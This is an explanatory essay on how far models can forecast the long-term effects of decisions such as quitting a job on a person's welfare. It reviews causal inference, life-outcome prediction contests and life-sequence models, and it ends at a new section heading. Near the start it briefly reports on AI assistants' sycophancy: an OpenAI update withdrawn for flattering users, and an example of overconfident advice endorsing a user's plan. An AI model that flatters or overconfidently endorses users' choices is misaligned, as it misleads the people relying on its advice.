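# How far any model can forecast the long-term effects of actions on a person's welfare

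## What forecasting an action's effect on a life involves

Forecasting the long-term effect of an action on a person's welfare means estimating how much better or worse that person's life will go, months or years later, with the action than without it. Doctors try to do this when they choose a treatment, social workers when they decide whether to intervene in a family, and people in general when they decide whether to marry or move house. AI systems now give advice on the same questions.

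People often ask AI assistants for advice on decisions such as whether to leave a job. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) examined conversations that about 639,000 users had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Users sought personal guidance in roughly 6 per cent of the conversations, and about a quarter of those concerned work and careers.

To advise a user well on whether to quit a job, the assistant would have to forecast three things. The first is events, such as whether the user finds another job, how long the savings last, and whether the old employer goes under next spring anyway. The second is how the user reacts to those events, since people get used to some things (a lower salary, perhaps) and never to others. The third is what would happen, and how the user would react, if the user stayed, which nobody can observe if the user quits. Anthropic gives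 an example of a verdict too confident for a one-sided account: telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The company also concedes that transcripts cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

This problem matters for how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train the model towards those rated highly. The ratings mostly record how a response struck someone before its consequences arrived. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT‑4o model flattering, and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this kind of training myopic and want developers to train for people's long-term wellbeing as well. To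 do that, a person or a model must forecast what will serve that wellbeing. Denton and colleagues grant that long-run outcomes are hard to attribute to a model's behaviour, because so much else happens to its users in the meantime.

### Outcome forecasts and effect forecasts

An outcome forecast concerns what will happen to a person: will this user be in work, or content, two years from now? An effect forecast concerns the difference an action makes to the person, compared with not taking it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate the two with a pair of weather examples. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas do not alter the weather. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. In symbols, let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the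 payoff. A small change in the action then changes the payoff by

∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term depends on the level of the outcome Y, so estimating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the action X₀ on the outcome. The second term is zero for carrying an umbrella, which doesn't change whether it rains, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which could only help by bringing rain.

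Some serious decisions depend largely on predicting something the decision won't change, just as the decision to carry an umbrella depends on whether it will rain. Hip and knee replacements bring months of painful recovery before they bring relief, so a patient who dies within the year goes through the pain with little or no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on American insurance claims to forecast such deaths. Of the patients it ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, roughly half died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 4.2 per cent of all patients. Forecasts can also help with part of the decision to leave a job. A forecast of how long the user would be out of work helps them decide how much to save first, but it isn't enough to decide whether to leave.

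A model can forecast people's welfare accurately without forecasting how an action affects it, as an invented example shows. A firm has 400 workers, half of whom rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and half at 4. Over the next year, half of each group quits, at random, and those who stay keep their old scores. Quitting raises the score by a point for half of those who quit and lowers it by a point for the rest, and nothing in the firm's records distinguishes the gainers from the losers. A model that repeats each worker's old score accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in the new scores, but its forecast for each worker is the same whether that worker quits or stays. (The gap between the two groups contributes a variance of 4, quitting contributes 0.5, and 4/4.5 is 0.89.) If quitting instead raised the score of everyone who quit by a point, the best model that ignores quitting would account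 for 94 per cent of the variation. The figure would be the same if quitting lowered all their scores by a point, so the model's accuracy can't be used to tell whether quitting helps or hurts.

In medicine, this confusion can kill patients. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that forecasts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour grew before treatment. The forecasts are accurate because patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner. A clinician who sees a forecast of short survival may withhold palliative radiotherapy, assuming the patient has too little time left to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so this rule denies treatment to the patients it would have helped most. A follow-up study of the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the untreated patients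 would die early, as forecast.

The record in education is mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for warning schools about likely dropouts found weak or no effects on the students. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the forecasts together with the advisers' help, and the help may well have caused most of the increase.

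Outcome forecasts can still be a reasonable guide to action. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) lists conditions that favour them: outcomes and effects are correlated, effects are much harder to estimate than outcomes, or the decision-maker only needs to rank people. Marketing is the standard example, since the biggest spenders often respond most to a promotion. Jobs may not work this way. The unhappiest worker in the office might gain most from leaving, or might be unhappy for reasons that would persist in another job.

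### Average effects and individual effects

To learn an action's effect from data, researchers compare people who acted with people who did not, but the two groups usually differed beforehand. Van Amsterdam and colleagues explain that correcting for this requires data on every factor that influences both the choice and the outcome. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning people to act or not by chance. According to *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), purely predictive methods can forecast what will happen under an intervention only if their data come from randomised trials.

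For *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who could not make up their minds tossed a virtual coin. Of some 22,500 usable tosses, 2,186 were about quitting a job. Six months later, those who had quit reported being 1.9 points happier than those who had stayed. Quitting may not have caused all of that gap, because the quitters may have had better prospects anyway. Because the coin toss was random, it allows an estimate of quitting's effect. Heads, which stood for quitting, raised the share who quit by 7 percentage points. If the coin affected happiness only through that choice, any difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups must come from the extra quitters. Dividing that difference by the difference in quitting rates gives an effect of 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3.

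A gain of 5.2 is hardly credible as a typical result on either the 1-to-10 happiness scale given in the working paper or the seven-point scale described in the journal version, Levitt (2020). The estimate is a ratio, and it is unstable because its denominator, the quitting gap, is small and uncertain. Its 95 per cent range runs from about 0.7 to 9.7. At two months the estimate was only 0.9, with a standard error of 1.8. Quitting probably helped, by an unknown amount, but the finding applies to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, most of whom had found the site through Levitt's own popular writing and podcasts.

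Even if the experiment were flawless, it would yield an average effect, the mean difference an action makes across a group. The user wants to know the individual effect, the difference the action makes to one person. No study can observe that, because the same person can't both quit a job and stay in it. In the first version of the invented firm, the average effect was zero even though every worker would have gained or lost a full point. Researchers can get closer to the individual effect by narrowing the group to people who resemble the user, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a trial large enough to do this for every relevant subgroup is infeasible.

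A person's starting happiness should help predict their later happiness, but it may reveal little about how much an action will change it. Across important decisions taken together (jobs, break-ups, moves and the like), Levitt estimated that making a change raised happiness by 2.2 points for people who began less happy than average and by 2.0 for those who began happier. Each estimate had a standard error of about 0.9, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups.

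### Welfare and its stand-ins

Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, whether or not it brings pleasure. Objective list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge and friendship contribute to welfare, in some versions even for a person who neither wants nor enjoys them. These theories can disagree about whether a change of job benefits someone. A person who leaves a dull, sociable office for a lonely and exhausting post they have always wanted may gain according to desire theories and lose according to the other two.

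None of this is easy to measure. Economists turned to preferences partly because they can observe people's choices but not their pleasure and pain. Levitt's results are hard to reconcile with that solution. If people's choices tracked their welfare, those who are undecided should do about equally well whichever option they take. But on important decisions, making a change raised happiness by an estimated 2.2 points after six months. A defender of preferences can reply that these people wanted more than happiness, and the data cannot rule that out.

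Most researchers use a proxy for welfare. Some use survey scores, such as happiness or life satisfaction. Others use life events, such as a death, an eviction or the loss of a job. Two researchers will rarely disagree about whether such an event occurred, but survey scores come closer to what people care about. However, some survey scores are only weakly correlated with each other. In Levitt's study of people who tossed a coin to help them make a major decision, happiness two months later had a correlation of 0.67 with how happy people thought their friends would rate them, but only 0.18 with believing they had made the correct decision. An adviser could therefore do well on happiness and poorly on whether people believe they chose correctly, or the reverse.

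### Horizon, information and scores

Any forecast about a life has a horizon and an information set. The horizon is the time between the last information used and the outcome, and the information set is everything the forecaster has about the person when making the forecast. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts of American children's school grades at age 15. The information set was 12,942 survey items gathered between birth and age 9, so the horizon was six years. Two children with identical entries receive identical forecasts, even if they differ in ways the survey missed. Some error therefore remains even with the best possible rule for making forecasts from the survey, and this is called irreducible error. Any additional error from failing to find that rule is called learning error.

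The best forecast of those grades had an R² of 0.19. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a forecast accounts for in new cases:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of guessing the average).

R² is 0 for a forecast only as accurate as guessing the average, 1 for a perfect forecast, and negative for a forecast worse than guessing the average. Because R² is based on squared errors, it overstates how much a forecast reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error). The forecast's typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from guessing the average, so an R² of 0.19 means a reduction of 10 per cent and an R² of 0.05 a reduction of about 2.5 per cent. If guessing the average typically misses people's life satisfaction by 2 points, the first forecast would miss by 1.8 and the second by 1.95. Halving the typical error requires an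 R² of 0.75.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of real cases a model flags and the share of its flags that are correct. If 100 people in 1,000 will lose their jobs this year and a model flags 150 people, 60 of them correctly, it has found 60 per cent of the cases and 40 per cent of its flags are correct, which gives an F1 of 0.48. A model that flagged no one would be right about 900 of the 1,000 people but have an F1 of zero, so plain accuracy is misleading when the event is rare. F1 also depends on how rare the event is, so scores for different events are not directly comparable.

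Skill is how much more accurate a model is than a simple benchmark, so it depends heavily on which benchmark is chosen. Suppose a model forecasts next year's life satisfaction with an R² of 0.40, but using the previous year's answer alone gives 0.36. The model's squared error is then only about 6 per cent lower than the benchmark's.

All of these scores compare a forecast with an outcome that is eventually observed. A forecast of an action's effect on one person can't be scored this way, because the effect is the difference between that person's outcomes with and without the action, and only one of those outcomes ever occurs. The nearest substitute is to group the people in a randomised trial by the effect a model forecasts for them, then check whether the average difference between treated and untreated people in each group matches the forecast.

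## Prediction contests using surveys and population registers

A single team's poor forecast doesn't show that the task is difficult, because the team may be at fault. Social scientists have therefore borrowed the common task method, a contest design from machine learning. An organiser chooses the outcomes to be forecast and gives all entrants the same training data, which include the histories and outcomes of some of the people. Entrants then use any technique they like to forecast outcomes for the holdout cases, the remaining people whose outcomes only the organiser can see. The organiser ranks entrants by a single measure of error on the holdout cases.

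Testing on hidden data matters because a flexible model can memorise its training data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known contest of this kind, some models reached an R² close to 1 on the families they had trained on and close to 0 on the hidden ones. Having many entrants also helps, because when many capable teams try and none does well, it is hard to blame the result on any one team.

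### Six outcomes at age 15

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran the Challenge in 2017 and received valid entries from 160 teams, as they report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data came from the same American study that Lundberg and colleagues used for their work on school grades. The study follows children born in large cities around 2000 and deliberately includes many whose parents were unmarried. Teams received the same 12,942 variables, recorded up to age 9, for 4,242 families. The variables came from interviews with mothers, fathers, teachers and the children, from vocabulary and reading tests, and from home visits.

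Teams forecast six outcomes at age 15. The two about the child were average school grades and grit, a short self-rating of perseverance. The other four were the household's material hardship (such as unpaid bills or missed meals), whether the household had been evicted, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had taken job training. None of these is a wellbeing measure, though going hungry or losing a home affects welfare.

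Teams could see the age-15 outcomes of half the families while building their models, which made the task easier than a true forecast. Someone forecasting in the year the children turned 9 would have had no age-15 outcomes from that generation to learn from, and Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that such a forecast would be harder.

Even so, nobody forecast any of the six outcomes accurately. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports the best R² for each: 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for eviction, 0.05 for job training and 0.03 for layoff. The typical error of the best hardship forecast was 12 per cent smaller than that of guessing the average, and the typical error of the best layoff forecast was 1.5 per cent smaller. These figures slightly overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because the organisers used the same holdout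 families to pick each winner and to score it.

For each outcome, the best entry predicted only slightly better than an ordinary regression on four variables chosen by a domain expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, all at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9, six years earlier. The regression also did better than many of the other entries. Thousands of further variables and months of work therefore added little to the accuracy of the predictions.

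The teams also failed on the same families. Squared error depended heavily on the family and only weakly on the forecasting technique. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Averaging helps only when forecasts err in different ways, so averaging the entries achieved little.

This agreement doesn't prove that the hardest cases were unpredictable in principle. They were mostly people far from the average, such as children with very high or very low grades and families that lost their homes, and cautious forecasts always have their largest errors on such people. Suppose 6 per cent of families are evicted, and a model gives every family a 6 per cent chance. Its squared error is 0.0036 for each family that keeps its home and 0.88 for each family that loses it. Two such models would agree perfectly about which families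 were hard to predict, although neither uses any information about individual families. The shared errors do suggest that no team had found a strong signal that the others had missed.

### Hundreds of outcomes from the same study

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and the organisers might have happened to pick hard ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict…*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to forecast 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the teenager eats breakfast. Instead of inviting teams, they ran one automated procedure on every outcome. It tried up to 15,160 models per outcome, combining two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of picking up to 50 variables and 17 kinds of model, each with many possible settings. The procedure chose the best model on one set of families and measured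 that model's accuracy on another, so its scores avoid the upward bias in the Challenge's scores.

Automation seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. The results were close on all five outcomes that appeared in both studies. For grades, the procedure's R² was 0.17, compared with 0.19 for the Challenge winner.

Across the 484 outcomes, the median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of them, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues measured skill as the chosen model's R² minus the R² of a regression on one automatically selected variable. The median skill was 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was 0.06. The table shows some of their results.

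| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² from one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Teenager's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver's rating of own health | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Teenager's average grades | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Caregiver's satisfaction with life | 0.15 | 0.12 |
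| Teenager's score on a depression scale | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Eviction | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Teenager's score on a happiness scale | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Eight of the ten most predictable outcomes were physical traits: various measures of height and weight, and skin colour. The other two were the caregiver's marriage and the household's income. All of these tend to persist, and for most of them a single variable did nearly as well as the full procedure. For height, the best single variable was the child's sex, with an R² of only 0.33. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 by hand, the simple model matched the full procedure's R² of 0.62.

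The R² values for the wellbeing measures are much lower. The value of 0.15 for the caregiver's satisfaction with life means that the typical error is about 8 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. Predictions of the teenager's happiness, with an R² of 0.03, are hardly better than that guess.

Parents' outcomes were easier to forecast than their children's. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes about a parent alone and 0.02 for outcomes about the teenager alone. The gap remained both among outcomes with an earlier measurement and among those without one, so it did not arise simply because interviewers had asked the parents the same questions before. Adult lives may be steadier. Scores that combine several questions were also more predictable than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02, probably because some of the noise in single answers cancels out.

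There are reasons to expect somewhat better results in future. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only 2,121 families, half the sample, and are keeping the other half for a check after peer review. With so few families, even choosing among the models is unreliable. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the chosen model did worse on new families than the one-variable regression, which the procedure could have chosen. They also did not try tabular foundation models, newer models that developers train in advance on many kinds of table so that they can learn more from a small one. Nobody knows yet how much these would improve the forecasts. A specialist working on a single outcome might also prepare the data better than an automated procedure can.

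The setting is also narrow, since the families come from one generation in large American cities and many are poor. The forecasts cover six years, while models in social services often forecast only weeks or months ahead, where accuracy is probably higher. But the researchers' task was easier in one respect, because they trained and tested their models on the same generation at the same age. A model in use has to forecast later years from patterns in earlier data, and those patterns may have changed.

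### More people or better questions

Two thousand families may be too few to learn from. A Dutch contest called PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) offers a way to check, because researchers attempted the same task with a small survey and with the records of a whole country. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to forecast which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023. Births suit a contest well because there is rarely any doubt about whether one has happened.

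The survey data came from the LISS panel, whose members regularly answer questions about work, health, relationships, values and plans for children. The data included more than 30,000 variables but covered few people, with 987 whose outcomes were known for training and 395 for scoring. Forty-one teams, with 147 researchers in all, submitted 69 models. The population registers covered about 4 million people for training and more than a million for scoring. They recorded income, jobs, education, housing, partnerships, and who each person's relatives, neighbours and colleagues were, but not what people wanted. Access was tightly restricted, and the 12 teams that worked on the registers produced 11 models.

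The best register model had an F1 of 0.59. It found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of the people it flagged had one. The best survey model had an F1 of 0.76. It found about the same share, 66 per cent, but 91 per cent of its flags were right. Because the survey holdout was small, the 95 per cent range for its F1 is wide, from 0.68 to 0.83. A regression on basic facts such as age, education, partnership and existing children scored far lower, with an F1 of 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey.

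These are good forecasts by the standards of the American study. The register model's R² was 0.35 and the survey model's was 0.53, though over a shorter horizon. An adviser who relied on them would still make many mistakes, since each model missed about a third of the people who went on to have a child.

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because 22 per cent of people in the survey sample had a child, compared with 15 per cent in the registers. A model's F1 score rises with this share even if the model is no better at distinguishing people who have a child from those who don't. The winning model on the register data identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of everyone else. At those rates, among 1,000 people of whom 150 have a child, it would make 96 correct flags and about 77 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.6. If 220 of the 1,000 had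 a child, it would make about 141 correct flags and 70 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.65.

Part of the survey's higher birth rate came from people dropping out, because the organisers knew the outcome for anyone who reported a new child before they stopped answering, but not for anyone who stopped without reporting one. Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in many of the missing outcomes for training, then removed births at random from the survey holdout until the rate there was also 15 per cent. After these changes, the survey model scored 0.63. When they ran both models on the same survey members, the register model had a larger mean squared error, 0.12 against 0.09. The survey model seems to keep a modest lead despite having learned from a tiny fraction of the people, though some of that lead may come from having trained on members of the same panel.

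Much of the rest came from asking people about their plans. A regression that used only whether and when people hoped to have a child scored 0.64, and 38 per cent of the submitted survey models beat it. When the organisers removed the questions about these intentions from the best model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Part of the 0.64 came from existing pregnancies, because people could answer that they or their partner were already pregnant. Asking people about their plans is likely to work less well for predicting events they don't choose, such as a layoff.

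More elaborate methods did not help. The winning register model was an ensemble of decision trees, which adds together many simple branching rules, and it used about 100 variables that its team had picked by hand. Another team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on some 19 million life histories, an approach similar to that of the Danish model life2vec, and scored 0.57. A third team also scored 0.57, by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 on short biographies generated from the registers, but it had inserted a tree model's forecast into each biography and attributed most of its score to those forecasts.

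The result for language models is weak evidence about how well they could predict. The team used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which was small even when the contest ran in 2024, and limits on memory and computing time kept each biography to about three pages.

Data on more people would not have helped much either. When Sivak and colleagues trained the best register model on a sample as small as the survey's, it scored 0.50. Its score rose with more data but had almost levelled off by about 100,000 people, although the register data included millions more. The survey model's gains shrank after about 1,000 people. These results cover only the winning model on each dataset, and a different type of model might have kept improving.

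The register data still improved the survey forecasts. A version of the survey model scored 0.63 by itself and 0.68 when the organisers gave it the register model's forecasts as an extra variable. Part of that gain came from variables that only the registers held. The rest came from the number of people in the registers, because register models brought no improvement when trained on samples of up to 500,000 people, but did when trained on the full 4 million.

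As in the Challenge, the best models tended to miss the same people. The top five register models all missed the same 21 per cent of those who had a child, and combining models did not raise the best score. Some of these misses are due to the length of the forecast, as the best model's hit rate fell over the three years, most steeply in the first months. Most babies born in the first half of 2021 had already been conceived when the data ended, so part of the model's overall score comes from detecting existing pregnancies rather than predicting a decision two years ahead.

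### Why a winning score is a floor

The best score in a contest is a lower bound on the accuracy possible with those data. We can't tell from it whether a better score is possible, because the remaining error could be irreducible or could be learning error that all the entrants shared. After the Challenge, Sara McLanahan, one of its organisers, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

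Any such floor also depends on the information available to the model. In PreFer, a few questions about plans to have children made roughly as much difference to the survey model as data on 4 million people made to the register model. Someone with access to medical records, or to a long conversation with each person, might predict better still. The best models also fell short of the limit the organisers had simulated from the biology of conception.

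None of these studies tested how well models forecast the effects of actions. The models received no information about the choices people made after the input data ended, so they could not compare the results of different choices. Even with that information, a model would have gained little in score by getting the effects of those choices right.

Suppose life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points. Half the people in a contest, selected at random, take an action that raises their satisfaction by 0.4 points, and the data record who took it. A model that captures this effect exactly gains only 0.01 in R², because the action contributes 0.04 to a total variance of 4. Another model could gain the same 0.01 from a pattern unrelated to the action's effect, and the two would rank equally.

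Effects can be knowable even when prediction scores are low. By 2020 researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using the Fragile Families data, and Salganik and colleagues ask how this apparent understanding can be reconciled with such poor forecasts. One answer they consider is that causal inference can provide understanding without the ability to predict individual lives. In the example above, a randomised trial with 5,000 people in each group would estimate the 0.4-point average effect with a standard error of only 0.04, even though the action accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. An adviser could then know that the action helps people on average but have almost no idea how satisfied any one of them will be.

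## Models trained on whole life histories

Most of the contest models learned from a table with one row for each person and one column for each variable. This format works well for fixed facts but poorly for histories. *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented man, James, who lives with his parents in Amsterdam until he is 19, moves alone to Leeuwarden, and returns within six months. The PreFer organisers' ready-made table of register data gave each person's type of household only at the end of 2019 and of 2020, so James's months in Leeuwarden would not appear in it.

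Some researchers now train models on a person's whole history instead, event by event. Their results make the strongest case that individual lives are predictable. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) contrast their work with the 160-team Fragile Families Challenge and conclude that, with highly detailed data, "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

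### How a life becomes a sequence

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Savcisens and colleagues built their model, life2vec, by turning Danish records of work and hospital contacts from 2008 to 2015 into sequences of tokens. Each record became an event, and each fact in it became a token. A month's salary might produce four tokens, for the industry, the town, the job and one of 100 income bands. The vocabulary had about 2,000 tokens. Each event also carried the person's age and the number of days since the start of 2008, so that the model could distinguish a gap of a week from a gap of a year. Each sequence began with the person's sex, month and year of birth, and origin, followed by the events in date order.

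A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers (280 in life2vec). A step called attention then adjusts each token's numbers according to the other tokens in the sequence, so sick leave can affect a prediction more after a cancer diagnosis than after a broken wrist.

Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers hid some of the tokens and trained the model to recover them from the rest. They also trained it to detect sequences in which they had swapped events. Neither task requires choosing an outcome to forecast, but a model can do them well only by learning regularities in people's lives. The income bands, for example, began as arbitrary labels and ended up arranged from lowest to highest. In the second stage, the researchers condensed each person's sequence into a single summary and trained the model to forecast a particular outcome, such as death, from it.

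### Early deaths in Denmark

The Danish registers cover about six million people, but the death forecasts covered only 2.3 million of them, aged 35 to 65. The life2vec model used records up to the end of 2015 to forecast who would die in the next four years.

News reports put life2vec's accuracy at 78.8 per cent. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), the group behind the model, explains that this figure was calculated as if half the people had died and half had survived, which makes random guessing 50 per cent accurate. The researchers made this adjustment because more than 95 per cent of the people survived, so a model that forecast survival for everyone would otherwise have been more than 95 per cent accurate. The adjusted figure, called balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that the model correctly identified.

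Judging by its published scores, life2vec correctly flagged about 70 per cent of the people who died and wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of the survivors. With the actual proportions of deaths and survivors, it would be about 87 per cent accurate. Always forecasting survival would be more accurate but would identify nobody at risk. Because survivors far outnumbered deaths, at most about a third of life2vec's flags would be correct. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, the health policy researcher Christina Silcox said, "I would not quit my job and go to the Bahamas based on this". Michael Ludkovski, who studies actuarial science, added that actuaries give each person a risk score instead of predicting whether that person will live or die.

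Savcisens and colleagues compared life2vec with simpler models, mainly using the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predicted and actual deaths. The table, from the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, gives both scores after correcting for people whose fate is unknown, such as emigrants.

| Model | What it learned from | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
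|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | Full sequence of events | 78.8% | 0.41 |
| Recurrent neural network | Full sequence of events | 77.8% | 0.37 |
| Feed-forward neural network | Counts of each token over a year | 76.8% | 0.34 |
| Logistic regression | Counts of each token over a year | 63.9% | 0.15 |
| Life table | Age and sex | 55.5% | 0.06 |

life2vec did far better than the life table and the regression, but only slightly better than the other neural networks. One of those networks received only counts of tokens, and it still came within 2 percentage points. Detailed records and a flexible model seem to have mattered more than the transformer did. Both types of record helped: with work records alone, life2vec's correlation was 0.32.

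Even these registers omit much of what kills people in middle age. Of the five deaths in or nearest to a region that the model rated very safe, two were from accidents, two from cancer and one from a heart attack. The model was also less likely to predict a death the later it occurred. As in the Challenge, the task was easier than a true forecast because the model was trained on other people's outcomes from the same period.

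The study came closest to welfare in a test of personality, in which the researchers used life2vec to predict how 1,417 people had responded to ten statements, including "I feel reasonably satisfied with myself overall" and "On most days, I feel cheerful and optimistic". Its scores were all below about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was not clearly better than the recurrent network on the two statements quoted here. Savcisens and colleagues do not intend life2vec as a tool for judging specific individuals.

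### Next events in Germany

Few countries have registers like Denmark's. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) needed data on far fewer people because it started from Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text. A model trained on text about apprenticeships doesn't need thousands of life histories to connect them with vocational certificates. The researchers wrote each life event as a line of text, such as the start of a full-time job as a mechanical engineer at age 24 in 1972. They then trained the model further on the histories of about 52,000 people from a German household survey and tested it on another 13,000.

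In its main test, *LifeSentence* cut each history at many points and had the model forecast which of 20 types of event came next. The model was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best benchmark, XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. When the forecast also had to give the right age, the model was right 35.3 per cent of the time and XGBoost 15.0 per cent. That is about 2.4 times as many correct forecasts, although the gain is given as threefold in the text of *LifeSentence*.

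LifeSentence is only slightly better than the benchmark at forecasting the next event, but much better at forecasting its timing. Part of the gain in timing may come from the scoring. The benchmark used a regression to forecast ages, which estimates an average and will often miss the exact year, while the language model gives a single likely age.

The way the researchers built the histories also makes some events easy to forecast. Most jobs and periods of study produce two events, a start and an end, and the start of military service almost always precedes its end. Where the survey had no record of early retirement, the researchers entered a retirement at 67, so a model can forecast it partly by learning their rule. The test also always has a next event to forecast, whereas a user who wants to know whether they will lose their job this year can't assume that any event is coming.

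Events that depart from the usual course of a life are much harder to predict. In a separate exercise, Liu and colleagues deleted one event from a complete history and had the model identify it. It identified 99 per cent of the missing job endings, but only 50 per cent of divorces and 25 per cent of widowhoods, even though its input included the later events. When the next event was a death, LifeSentence forecast it 29.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10.3 per cent for XGBoost.

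The researchers also had the model write out the rest of each history, which covered 23 years on average. Of the event types that appeared in either the forecast or the real history, about 63 per cent appeared in both, compared with 52 per cent for XGBoost. This measure does not account for when events happened or how often. When the researchers gave the model the type of a coming event and had it forecast only the date, it was wrong by 4.2 years on average.

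*LifeSentence* also estimates yearly income and life satisfaction, but these are not forecasts, because the model received a person's entire sequence of events, including those after the year in question. Liu and colleagues compared group averages of these estimates with the real averages. Estimated incomes rose faster for graduates and fell for women after a birth, as real incomes did. Estimated life satisfaction fell after a diagnosis, as real scores did, but was too high throughout.

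*LifeSentence* does not report prediction errors for individuals on these measures. A model could match the group curves perfectly by assigning every graduate the average graduate's income, without predicting any differences between graduates. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap between men and women might come from stereotypes in Mistral's training text rather than from the German data.

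### Lives as text, and medical histories

Verhagen and colleagues go further in turning lives into prose, with software that writes each person a "book of life" from records scattered across the Dutch registers. A book might describe whom the person lived with and when. A researcher chooses which facts and which other people to include, so a book can contain shorter books about a partner or housemates. For PreFer, the team produced more than 100 million books, in many versions, about 4 million people. They say evidence that the method works is still limited. Register data also contain nothing about how people experience their lives, which is a serious gap when forecasting welfare.

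Other researchers apply transformers to medical histories. TransformEHR, built on health records, forecasts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, but the user has to supply the date of the visit. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko and colleagues use transformers that can generate further events in a medical history. Illness matters a great deal to welfare, but people with the same diagnosis can differ widely in how well their lives go. None of the models described here has a published score for forecasting a particular person's future satisfaction.

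### Why the contests look bleaker

Much of the contrast between life2vec and the Challenge comes from the choice of score. Squaring life2vec's correlation of 0.41 gives 0.17, which is the R² its flags would have if the researchers converted them into probabilities. The best R² for school grades in the Challenge was 0.19. life2vec also forecast who would leave Denmark, with a balanced accuracy of 73 per cent. That sounds impressive, but the correlation was 0.17 and its square is 0.03, the same as the Challenge's best R² for layoffs. (Risk scores would carry more information than flags, so these figures somewhat understate what the model could do.)

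Next-event accuracy, by contrast, is high because models learn the usual order of events and common events make up most of the score. A model could therefore score well without ever forecasting a divorce, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to marry. The contests instead required predictions of particular outcomes, some of them rare, such as eviction.

Forecast horizons also differ, since the next event may be only months away while the Challenge's outcomes came six years after the data. Sequence models become less accurate over longer periods, as life2vec did with later deaths. Sivak and colleagues found that a transformer trained on life sequences did about as well as decision trees at forecasting the same outcome from the same Dutch registers.

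These models are therefore evidence that detailed histories improve predictions, especially of deaths and of the timing of ordinary events. But the contests' finding that most of the variation between individuals is unexplained still holds.

### Generated lives are not effect forecasts

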